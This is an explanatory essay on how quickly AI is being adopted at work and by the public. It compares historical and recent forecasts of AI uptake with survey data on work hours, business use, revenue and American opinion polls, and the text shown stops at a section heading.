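Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this kind of history into a general model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it takes five of them off production to redesign how everyone works. Output falls to 95 units. The five have made something valuable, but it doesn't appear in the accounts, so the firm looks 5% less productive. Later the new methods raise output to 110, and the firm looks more productive than it is, because nobody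 counts the earlier redesign as an investment. Measured productivity dips and then climbs, forming a J when plotted over time.

Most use of AI at work still adds it to an existing process, much as factories first attached electric motors to their old shafts. A lawyer who uses a chatbot to summarize a contract speeds up one step and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. Gallup's results fit this pattern, since far more employees report a productivity benefit than a transformed workplace. Chatterji and colleagues also found that companies that had spent more per employee on research and on overheads, which include management and training, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. That would make sense if AI pays off only alongside other investments, though these companies may simply have more money to experiment.

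The J-curve is difficult to test yet. It predicts little or no measured gain at first, but so does the view that AI isn't very useful for most work. The finding that nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity fits both. Better evidence for the J-curve would be firms visibly investing in reorganization. Three in four employees are unaware of any clear plan for AI, so many firms don't seem to have got that far.

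Forty years is also probably too long a delay to expect for AI. Factory buildings last for decades, but a law firm can change how it reviews contracts without altering its building. Adoption is more likely to be slowed by rules about confidential data, questions about who is responsible for mistakes, and the time it takes people to agree on a new way of working.

### Could agents shorten this stage?

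An AI agent is a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using other software. Someone who expects a short wait can argue that the comparison with electricity holds for chatbots but not for agents. A chatbot's user has to split the job into pieces, write the requests, check the answers and combine them. An agent that can take over the whole job requires much less rearranging around it. It can also do some of the reorganizing itself, which an electric motor could not, for example by writing the code that connects two old databases.

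This is a serious argument, but it applies mainly where ability is the obstacle. A hospital that won't let its secretaries paste patient records into a chatbot is unlikely to be quicker to give an agent access to the whole records system. People may also notice an agent's mistakes only after several further steps, which makes questions of liability harder.

The 2026 data don't yet show agents deepening AI use across the economy. Chatterji and colleagues separated the text produced by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the rest and found that Codex contributed little to the growth up to March. After that, more firms adopted AI and more employees used it daily, but the share of work hours it assists didn't rise.

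That last measure would be slow to detect agents, though. If an accountant spent 20 minutes explaining a task to an agent, which then did work that would have taken two days, the Real-Time Population Survey would count 20 minutes of assisted work. For time saved, the accountant would choose "more than 4 additional hours," the same answer as someone who saved five. If people used agents instead of long chatbot sessions, assisted hours could even fall while AI did more of the work.

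The August figures show a faint sign of this. Reported savings were about 21 minutes per hour of use in late 2024 and again in May, then rose to about 24 in August. But this is a single quarter, and the survey's other results for that quarter look odd. To measure what agents do, the economists would need to add higher brackets for time saved or ask how many tasks AI finished without help.

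## What did forecasters expect before ChatGPT, and were they right?

Most of the well-known forecasts were wrong, some too high and others too low. Business analysts expected most office workers to converse with software every day by 2022, and several companies promised driverless taxis by about 2020. Staff at OpenAI reportedly guessed that ChatGPT would attract at most 100,000 users in its first week, but it had a million within five days. Hardly anyone tried to predict whether the public would approve of AI. The most famous surveys of experts asked when AI would be *able* to do things, although people often misread the answers as forecasts of adoption.

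### Half of all work by 2055

The consultancy McKinsey made the most detailed of the slow forecasts in January 2017. According to the World Economic Forum's *Nearly half of current jobs could be automated by 2055* (2017), McKinsey expected machines to be capable of nearly half of all current work by 2055, and thought politics and public sentiment could delay this by as much as 20 years. The headline changed "work" to "jobs", which is a different claim because machines could take over half the activities in every job without replacing any whole job.

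McKinsey thought in 2017 that existing technology could in principle already do about half of people's work activities. The summary obscures this too, by making 2055 sound like the year the technology would be ready. Most of the wait until then was for companies to turn the technology into products, for the products to become cheaper than workers, and for employers to adopt them. McKinsey allowed roughly 8 to 28 years for adoption, counting from when a product appeared.

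McKinsey's 2023 report *The economic potential of generative AI* forecasts that half of work activities will be automated between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, "roughly a decade earlier" than its previous estimate. The main reason for the change was that AI could now do more, particularly understand ordinary language, which is required for activities that take up a quarter of all work time. McKinsey did not argue that it had underestimated how willing employers or the public were to use AI, so the revision corrected a mistake about capability.

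It is too early to check either version. eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs* reports a later McKinsey estimate that available technology could theoretically automate activities that fill 57% of American work hours, although adoption might take several decades. This headline also refers to jobs, although the estimate is about hours. Generative AI assisted with about 6% of work hours in spring 2026, but assisting with an hour of work is much less than automating it.

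ChatGPT's fast start doesn't refute the range of 8 to 28 years either. The range describes how long a technology takes to spread through most of its market, and ChatGPT won't have been out for eight years until November 2030. Chatbots could reach half of adults in three years and still take ten or more to reach nearly everyone who will ever use them.

### The bets at OpenAI

The people who built ChatGPT also expected a slow start. According to *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, some employees who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI's president then announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users in five days.

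The story comes from one employee, and a bet about one week doesn't show what anyone expected for the following years. But these people can't have been surprised by what the model could do, because they had been working with it. They underestimated the effect of putting a model on a free web page where anyone could type to it. They had seen demand mainly from software developers, who had to write a program before they could do much with a model.

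### Talking to software at work

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, made the opposite mistake. In January 2019, it predicted that 25% of "digital workers" would use a virtual assistant for employees every day by 2021, up from less than 2% (Gartner, 2019). Six months later, *Chatbots Will Appeal to Modern Workers* (Goasduff, 2019) gave Gartner's forecast that 70% of white-collar workers would use "conversational platforms" daily by 2022. The second figure is nearly three times the first, though it uses a looser measure that would count a worker who asked a help-desk bot to reset a password.

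Both forecasts were far too high. Gallup found that 4% of American employees used AI at work daily in the spring of 2023. Gartner's 25% would have been right even by then only if no more than about one employee in six was a digital worker. By August 2026, the share of employees using AI daily had risen to 16%. If half of all employees are white-collar, and all the daily users are among them, then 32% of white-collar workers used AI daily, less than half the share Gartner had forecast for 2022.

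Gartner was right that office workers would want to converse with software, but it expected employers to buy the assistants and many of them to be voice-operated. It predicted that 25% of employees' interactions with applications would be by voice by 2023, up from under 3% in 2019, partly because people who had an Amazon Echo at home would want something similar at the office. In another release, Gartner predicted a "post-app era" within five years in which Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana would probably remain dominant. Microsoft began to retire Cortana in 2023. ChatGPT, which did spread, was a website where people typed their questions, and OpenAI had no phone, speaker or office software to build it into. Many workers started using it before their employers had made any decision about it.

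Goasduff attributed the expected growth to millennials' supposed demand for instant digital connections. In 2026, the Americans most likely to use chatbots daily were those aged 30 to 49, most of whom are millennials. This guess about who would use chatbots has been more accurate than the predicted date.

Gartner was more cautious by 2022. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, it projected that AI would automate 10% of customer service agents' interactions by 2026, up from an estimated 1.6%, according to Edge Middle East's *Gartner forecasts conversational AI end-user spending to reach nearly $2 billion*. The forecast period ends this year, but only a matching estimate from Gartner could show clearly whether the projection was right.

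The inventor Ray Kurzweil had also predicted a shift to speech, twenty years before Gartner. In the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, and would make most routine purchases and reservations through a "virtual personality". By 2019 they would mostly communicate with computers by speech and gesture, and would be starting to form relationships with automated personalities. People still mostly typed in both years. The prediction about relationships is harder to fault, because Kurzweil said only that they would be starting, and a few people did have chatbot companions by 2019.

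The best forecast of the product came from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who in August 2021 wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like", a fictional history of the next five years. In 2022 of that history, companies tune large language models to answer questions and hold conversations, and people find the results fun but erratic. Money then pours into new apps, most of which don't work yet, and AI assistants mature in 2026. Kokotajlo extended trends in language models instead of asking which earlier product AI most resembled. He didn't predict what share of people would use these chatbots, so the post can't be scored on the speed of adoption. People also wrote many other scenarios at the time, and they remember this one because it turned out to be fairly accurate.

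### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest case of forecasters expecting a technology too soon. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In August 2016 Ford promised to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021. A month later, Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer predicted that driverless cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and Argo AI, the driverless-car company that Ford backed, shut down in 2022.

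AI researchers had less to sell, but they were optimistic too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They gave an even chance that AI would drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023, respondents gave later dates for truck driving than the 2016 group had. The American company Aurora began hauling freight without a human driver in Texas in 2025, but only on a few highway routes, which are a small part of truck drivers' work.

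Waymo, Google's sister company, runs the largest driverless passenger service in the United States. By early 2026 it was providing several hundred thousand paid rides a week in a handful of metropolitan areas, a small number compared with the hundreds of millions of car trips Americans make each day.

Self-driving car companies missed their target dates because their cars couldn't drive without human supervision in enough places and conditions, not because passengers stayed away. Waymo found plenty of customers once its cars could drive unsupervised. The American Automobile Association found in 2016 that three in four US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and 61% still were in 2025. The minority who aren't afraid are more than enough to fill a few thousand cars, but fear could still limit a much larger service.

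Safety problems did end one company's robotaxi plans. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Here too the service stopped because of regulators, not a lack of passengers.

Forecasters who saw a good demonstration of a self-driving car tended to expect a product too early, while the OpenAI staff who knew their chatbot's faults expected too little of it. Both groups misjudged how much errors would matter. A car that drives well 99% of the time still needs a driver, because the remaining 1% could kill someone, but a chatbot that is right much less often can be useful, since the user can ignore a bad answer or ask again.

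### Did experts forecast a 77-year adoption lag?

The 2016 survey also produced two often-quoted dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, they gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years, or by 2061. Other researchers were asked about the full automation of labor, and on average they gave it a 50% chance within 122 years, or by 2138.

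People often treat the 77 years between the two forecasts as an adoption lag. On this reading, the experts believed that machines would be able to do everything by 2061, but that society would take until 2138 to adopt them fully.

The questions don't support this. They defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, "machines could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply, so the machines need not be in use anywhere. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the organizers' own account of the results, shows that the definition of machine intelligence ended with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025), shows that the later surveys included the same instruction in both definitions.

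An earlier version of that paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), raised the possibility that some respondents had taken the labor question to be about adoption despite the instructions. This would explain why respondents expected machine intelligence at every task decades before the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts points out that, logically, it should come no earlier. The published version no longer mentions this possibility and says the cause of the gap is unknown.

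The other answers count against the idea that researchers added decades for adoption whenever they thought about occupations. Those asked to name a year gave median answers of 10 years for truck drivers and 13.5 years for retail salespeople, which leaves little room for any adoption lag, let alone one of 77 years. Such a long delay could apply only to the last few jobs, but a preference for human judges or priests would not explain it, because the definitions excluded aspects of work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury.

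The researchers also contradicted themselves in a way unrelated to adoption. Before forecasting when all occupations would be automatable, each was asked to pick one that would be among the last. The median forecast was 100 years for that occupation but 90 years for all occupations, even though all occupations can't be automatable until that one is.

The size of the gap isn't stable, either.

| Survey | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every job | Gap |
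|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2025 paper gives 2136 for the 2016 labor date, which shortens the first gap by two years. If these gaps were adoption lags, researchers would have added 27 years to their estimate of the lag between 2016 and 2022, then cut 35 years from it in 2023. ChatGPT might explain some of the fall, but the rise is hard to explain.

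Smaller changes in wording also moved the answers a lot. In 2023, researchers who were asked to name the year by which machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the probability of its arrival by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years. That difference reflects the wording of the question, not a lag between capability and adoption. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, thinks the gap between tasks and occupations arises in the same way, because researchers who had never considered the question made up an answer on the spot. That is the most likely explanation, although a few respondents may well have been thinking of adoption. To find out, a survey would have to ask the same people when machines could do a job and when most employers would use them for it.

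### How well experts predicted what AI could do

The 2016 survey's forecasts of what AI would be able to do looked excellent at first. Alexander scored its 32 specific milestones in 2023 and found that six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The only result outside the researchers' 90% range was that AI still couldn't beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

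The 2022 survey, which ended a few months before ChatGPT's release, was much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived earlier than forecast, and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. AI had already reached some of these milestones when the survey went out. For example, it had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027.

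Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five for a moderately hard task, whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group looks good partly by luck. Its longest forecasts have also proved too late since 2023. The group expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in 2051 and to prove publishable theorems in 2066, but AI systems have now done both.

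Superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in past tournaments, did no better. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes a 2021 contest in which they predicted AI models' scores on two difficult tests. They expected the best model of June 2022 to solve about 13% of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50%. They expected a score of 57% on multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and the result was 68%.

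According to the same blog, AI progressed faster in language than researchers in the 2016 survey expected, and more slowly in robotics and games. Products followed a similar pattern, with driverless cars arriving later than expected and chatbots surprising nearly everyone.

Experts disagree about what AI can already do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks could feasibly be automated immediately. The median answer was 21.5%, rising to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. A year before the survey, McKinsey had put the immediate share at about half. The same forecast can therefore look fast or slow depending on which estimate of the present one accepts.

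### What kind of mistake was it?

The table sorts the forecasts by what seems to have gone wrong. Some cases are debatable. Gartner was wrong about the form of the product, but the assistants of 2019 were also bad at conversation, and voice assistants might have spread if Siri had been as capable as ChatGPT.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 1999 | People create most text by speech by 2009 | They still typed | Form of the product |
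| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021 | Not achieved | Capability |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most rides driverless within five years | Hardly any were | Capability |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Even chance that AI can replace truck drivers by 2027 | A few driverless routes so far | Capability, probably |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Half of work activities automated around 2055 | Revised to 2045; not yet due | Capability |
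| Gartner, January 2019 | 25% of digital workers use an assistant daily by 2021 | 4% of US employees used any AI daily in 2023 | Form of the product |
| Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None | Capability |
| Goasduff, July 2019 | 70% of white-collar workers use conversational platforms daily by 2022 | 16% of US employees used any AI daily in August 2026 | Form of the product |
| Superforecasters, 2021 | 13% on a mathematics test by June 2022 | 50% | Capability |
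| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI assistants come of age in 2026 | Broadly right | None obvious |
| OpenAI staff, 2022 | At most 100,000 users in the first week | A million in five days | Form and price |

People still talk about these forecasts, so they are probably more extreme than average, and they can't show how often forecasters in general predicted uptake that was too fast or too slow. But the main error in each row was about something other than people's willingness to use AI. The forecasters who were too optimistic mostly had a product that didn't work well enough yet, or the wrong product. The OpenAI staff came closest to underestimating willingness, but they seem instead to have underestimated how many people would try something that was free and took a minute to start.

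One reason for the empty category is that forecasters seldom made testable claims about willingness. McKinsey's 20 years of possible delay is a rare attempt to quantify it, but the figure combines public sentiment with politics and other factors. The surveys deliberately excluded the subject. The Grace surveys included the instruction about juries, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) told respondents in its survey of the American public to ignore tasks that are "legally or culturally restricted to humans", according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. That was sensible in a study of capability, but it removed the cases in which public attitudes would matter most.

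None of the forecasts in the table predicted public acceptance of AI, such as what share of people would trust it in a given year or whether more people would expect it to do good than harm. Dated forecasts that society would take decades to accept AI are hard to find, and so are any that the growth of ChatGPT has refuted. Polls documented the fear of driverless cars well, but they measured how people felt at the time, and few people wrote down how they expected those feelings to change.

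## How have forecasts made since ChatGPT done?

So far, forecasts of how much people would use AI have been more accurate than forecasts of what it would be able to do. In 2025 a panel of experts expected AI to assist 4% of American work hours by the end of that year, and it assisted 5.7%. The same experts thought AI would need until 2030 to solve 75% of a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it solved 94% of them by September 2026. Most of the adoption forecasts are for 2027 or later, though, so they can't be fully scored yet.

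### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to survey it every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. Roughly 35% work in AI policy, 30% in computer science, 20% in economics and 15% in the AI industry. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

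Most of the questions come with a date, a source that will settle them and a fallback in case that source disappears. For many of them, panelists give a middle estimate, a low one that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high one that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Their pay depends partly on accuracy, under a scoring rule that on average pays people most for reporting what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

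Despite this care, so many panelists misunderstood one adoption question, about AI tutoring in schools, that Murphy and colleagues left out the answers.

The experts may also be unrepresentative. The organizers drew up lists of about 4,000 people, and fewer than one in ten took part. Weighting the answers to match the original lists didn't change the main results, but weighting can't correct for people who declined because they think such forecasts are worthless.

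| Median forecast for the United States | Starting figure | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2027 | Experts, 2030 | Public, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 2.0% | 4% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | | 10% | 15% | |
| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | | 7% | 20% | 12% |

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts expected AI to assist 9% of work hours or less in 2030, which is below the public's median, and another quarter expected 30% or more.

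Their written reasons suggest what they disagree about. Those with high forecasts point out that Microsoft, Google and others are building AI into software people already use at work, so nobody has to decide to adopt it. Those with low forecasts reply that organizations are slow to change how they work, and that bartenders and plumbers have little use for a chatbot. The point about bartenders and plumbers concerns how high adoption can eventually go, and early data give very little information about that.

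### Hours of work

One of these forecasts, on the share of work hours that generative AI assists, has already reached its target date. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that share every quarter in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. The figure of 5.7% for the end of 2025 comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, counts this as one of many cases in which forecasters expected too little.

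At least three-quarters of the experts gave middle estimates that were too low. The estimates weren't very far off, though, because the typical expert gave a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 2.5% and 6%, and it did.

But the experts had started from a figure that was too low. The organizers told them that AI had assisted 2.0% of work hours in September 2024. The economists who ran the survey later revised their estimates and put the share for November 2024 at 4.1%. That means the share had passed the experts' forecast for the end of 2025 about a year before they made it.

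This makes it hard to say whether the experts underestimated growth. They saw a share of 2.0% and expected it to double by the end of 2025, quadruple by the end of 2027 and grow ninefold by the end of 2030. On the revised figures, it grew by only about 40% by the end of 2025. If the experts had seen 4.1% and applied the same multiples, they would have forecast 8% for 2025, much too high, and 37% for 2030. Adding the same number of percentage points to 4.1% would have given about 6% for 2025, very close to the revised figure, and 20% for 2030. Todd is right that the published forecast was too low, but that is weak evidence that experts underestimated the pace of adoption.

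The 4.1% is also imprecise. Murphy and colleagues note that it is the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%. The error is probably similar from one quarter to the next, so changes over time are more reliable than the level.

Extending the recent trend gives a rough check on the later forecasts. According to the FRED Blog, the share rose to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The survey's next result, for August, was 5.3%, and the projection depends heavily on which figure it uses.

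| Projection from November 2024 (4.1%) | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Through May 2026 (6.3%), same number of points each year | 8.7% | 13% |
| Through May 2026, same percentage growth each year | 10% | 24% |
| Through August 2026 (5.3%), same number of points each year | 6.2% | 8% |
| Through August 2026, same percentage growth each year | 6.5% | 10% |
| Median expert's forecast | 8% | 18% |

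In the summer of 2026, the experts' 18% looked reasonable because it fell between the two projections. Including the August figure puts both projections well below 18%, and the public's 10% now looks better.

A single quarter shouldn't settle this, because the estimates move by half a point to a full point between quarters, about as much as the share grows in a year. Economists at the St. Louis Fed put the share at 5.2% in January and February 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed, so the estimates for the year to August are 5.7%, 5.2%, 6.3% and 5.3%.

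The August figure is almost exactly on a straight line between the experts' forecasts for 2025 and 2027. The experts underestimated the starting level and have so far overestimated the growth. These errors roughly cancel, but they won't keep doing so if growth stays slow. To get from 5.3% to 18% by the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 32% a year, twice the rate since late 2024. Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027 would require the share to more than double in about 16 months, though Todd thought in October that the forecast could still be on track.

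The forecast could also be wrong if AI becomes good enough to need less of people's time. The survey counts only the time people spend using AI, and some panelists thought the measured share might level off or fall while AI's effect on work kept growing.

### Companions and driverless cars

In July 2025 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a polling organization, found that 6% of American adults used AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert expected 10% by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2030 and 30% by the end of 2040. These forecasts rise in almost a straight line, by about 1.6 percentage points a year until 2030 and 1.5 after that. On this path, the share would be about 8% at the end of 2026. The first forecast can be checked in January 2028.

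Most other figures about AI companions can't be used to score the forecast, because they measure something else. In the same AP-NORC poll, 16% of adults, and 25% of those under 30, had *ever* used AI for companionship. Character.AI, which offers chats with invented characters, reportedly had 20 million monthly users, but that figure doesn't show how many were American adults or used it every day. Anthropic found that just under 3% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude, were about emotional or psychological needs. That share doesn't show how many people have such conversations daily, since someone who has one a day among thirty others would still be a daily user.

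The result will also depend on the poll's wording. AP-NORC let respondents decide what companionship meant. The panel's rules allow any credible national poll about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", which is much broader. Someone who complains to ChatGPT about a bad day at work might say yes to emotional support and no to companionship. If the pollster in 2027 uses the longer list, the share could reach 10% even if people's behavior doesn't change.

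The panel's forecast that driverless cars would provide 7% of ride-hailing trips in 2027 already looks too high. Murphy and colleagues estimated the starting share at 0.27%, based on Waymo's 250,000 paid rides a week in spring 2025 and about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day nationwide. If the total stays the same, a 7% share means 6.7 million driverless rides a week. Unless competitors such as Tesla supply many of them, Waymo would have to grow more than fourfold every year to average that in 2027. In early 2026 Waymo was still providing several hundred thousand rides a week, less than 1% of the total.

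Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, but not on this question. Their median forecast for 2027 was 2%, which would require Waymo to grow about two-and-a-half-fold each year. That is fairly close to the pace panelists described; one wrote that Waymo was "more-than-doubling every year." The public's forecast of 5% was also lower than the experts'. Experts were too optimistic about driverless cars in 2016, and they may have made a milder version of the same mistake in 2025.

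### What might slow adoption

The panel also made one of the few forecasts about people's willingness to use AI. At the end of 2030, the organizers will ask the experts which of nine obstacles significantly slowed adoption compared with common expectations in 2025. The median expert predicted that 40% of the panel would pick unreliable AI, and that the same share would pick the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems and ways of working. The predictions were lower, at 30 to 35%, for regulation and for cultural resistance, which covers fear of job losses and a preference for dealing with humans.

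The experts put practical problems ahead of public attitudes, though they didn't expect a majority to blame any single obstacle. Some of those who expected little resistance argued that people will use a good enough product whatever they think of it. Others thought resistance would grow once people started losing their jobs to AI.

This forecast is weaker than the others because the panel's opinion will decide the answer. If most of the panel says in 2030 that cultural resistance slowed adoption, that will show what experts believe without measuring how many people refused to use AI.

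### Forecasts about tasks and firms

Economists have made similar-sounding forecasts that measure something different. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated how many of the economy's tasks AI would change within ten years. He started from the estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and assumed that using it would be profitable for about 23% of those, or about 4.6% of all tasks.

AI already assists more than 4.6% of work hours, but this doesn't show that the ten years of change Acemoglu forecast took place in two. A task counts towards his figure only if using AI for it saves enough money to be worth the cost, while the survey of work hours counts assisted hours whether or not they save anything. If a bookkeeper spends an hour asking a chatbot about a spreadsheet and then does the work by hand, the survey still counts that hour. If AI takes over the bookkeeping completely, the task counts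 in full towards Acemoglu's figure, but there may be no worker left to report any assisted hours.

The 4.6% is also only one part of a productivity estimate, and has to be multiplied by the average saving on each task. If AI cut the cost of those tasks by 10%, for example, the overall saving would be less than half a percent. Testing the forecast would require knowing how much AI has raised productivity, and nine in ten executives have so far reported no effect at their own firms.

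Acemoglu's method doesn't show how the change is spread over the ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds a timeline based on how the commercial web and cloud computing spread, and assumes that AI affects a wider range of occupations. The timeline is again a forecast by analogy, though cloud computing, like chatbots, could spread over existing networks.

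Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* with Arvind Narayanan, predicted that adoption in 2025 would be far slower than expected. The prediction can't be scored properly because it included no number, and it isn't clear whose expectations he meant. It was wrong compared with the panel's 4% of work hours, but it looks a lot better against what some AI companies were promising. One panelist recalled that the head of Anthropic had expected AI to do 90% of American coding within six months, and called that forecast "a fantastic dud."

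In July 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 80% of the American businesses in Ramp's data would pay for AI by 2028, up from nearly 40% at the time. By September 2026, the share was more than half. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through 40% in July 2025 would have reached about 61% by September 2026 if it hits 80% at the start of 2028, or about 55% if it hits 80% at the end of that year. The projection is on track or somewhat behind, which is a good result for a method that Epoch AI itself called naive. Even if it comes true, it will apply only to Ramp's customers, not to American firms in general.

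Firms' plans may be a worse guide. The executives surveyed in mid-2026 expected, on net, only 4% of firms to start using AI over the next three years. In the Census Bureau's survey of American businesses, the share using AI rose by at least that much between early May and late September. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in similar surveys of executives about seven in ten firms already used AI, which leaves fewer to start. Still, managers with no plans for AI today may not be good at predicting what their staff will use in 2029.

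### Capability and revenue

In October 2026, Todd looked back at 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Most of Todd's evidence is about what AI can do. The panel's median expert expected the best model to solve 31% of the problems in the FrontierMath mathematics test by the end of 2025, and it solved 40%. The experts also gave a 20% chance that by 2030 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027.

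In April and May 2026, panelists again rated how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed.

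The share of work hours has not beaten the forecasts by as much as the mathematics scores did, even allowing for agents whose work the survey may miss. It should have if better models quickly led to more use. Todd's review contains a similar contrast. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Revenue, on the other hand, grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the figure reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI advances extremely fast, had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd may have guessed too high, with a middle estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, but in October still thought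 revenue was within the estimate's range.

Customers are spending a lot on AI, but these numbers are a poor measure of how many people use it. At $20 a month, it would take more than 400 million subscribers to bring in $100 billion a year. In April 2025 only about 4% of ChatGPT's users paid. If 4% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users paid $20 a month, they would bring in less than $12 billion a year, and three times that share would bring in about $35 billion. Most of the money must come from other sources, probably businesses, software developers and people on expensive plans. Anthropic earns its revenue with far fewer consumer users than OpenAI has.

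Revenue is better evidence of how heavily paying customers use AI than of how many people use it. A company that spends $1 million a year on coding agents adds as much revenue as about 4,200 ordinary subscribers, though perhaps only fifty of its employees use the agents. Someone who uses the free version of ChatGPT every day adds none, apart from any advertising revenue. Revenue also depends on prices. If competition halved the price of a subscription and the number of subscribers rose by 50%, revenue from them would fall by a quarter.

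## Do people come to accept AI as they use it?

Americans mostly haven't come to accept AI as they use it more, at least so far. The share of U.S. adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled since the summer of 2023, while the share who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed at about half. Frequent users do think better of AI, but probably in part because people who already liked it started using it first. The American gap between use and approval looks more likely to last than to close with further use.

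### Four years of polls

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. That year, 37% were more concerned and 18% more excited. The table shows the later answers alongside Pew's figures for ChatGPT use.

| Pew survey | More concerned | More excited | Use of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | Released two weeks earlier |
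| Summer 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% (early 2024) |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% (early 2025) |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% (February) |

Concern rose by 14 points in the first eight or nine months after ChatGPT's release and has hardly moved since. Fewer than one in five adults had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, so a lot of people must have become worried without trying it. News coverage probably mattered more, because prominent AI researchers were warning that spring that the technology could be catastrophic. Concern has not fallen as the number of users has grown, which it should have if use won people over.

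The 2026 answers come from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five recent surveys. All five found more negative than positive views, although the size of the gap depends on the answers people can choose from. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did.

The same thing happens with questions about the next 20 years. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to affect society negatively, 16% expected a positive effect, and 31% chose "equally positive and negative". NORC didn't offer that last answer in November 2025, and 54% said AI would make society worse while 37% said better. A writer can therefore make the public look hopeful or gloomy by choosing between the 37% and the 16%.

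People are a little less negative about AI's effect on their own lives. In the Pew survey, 31% expected AI to affect them for the worse and 23% for the better. But 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. An AP-NORC poll reported in October found almost the same share, 64% (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Who uses AI and who likes it

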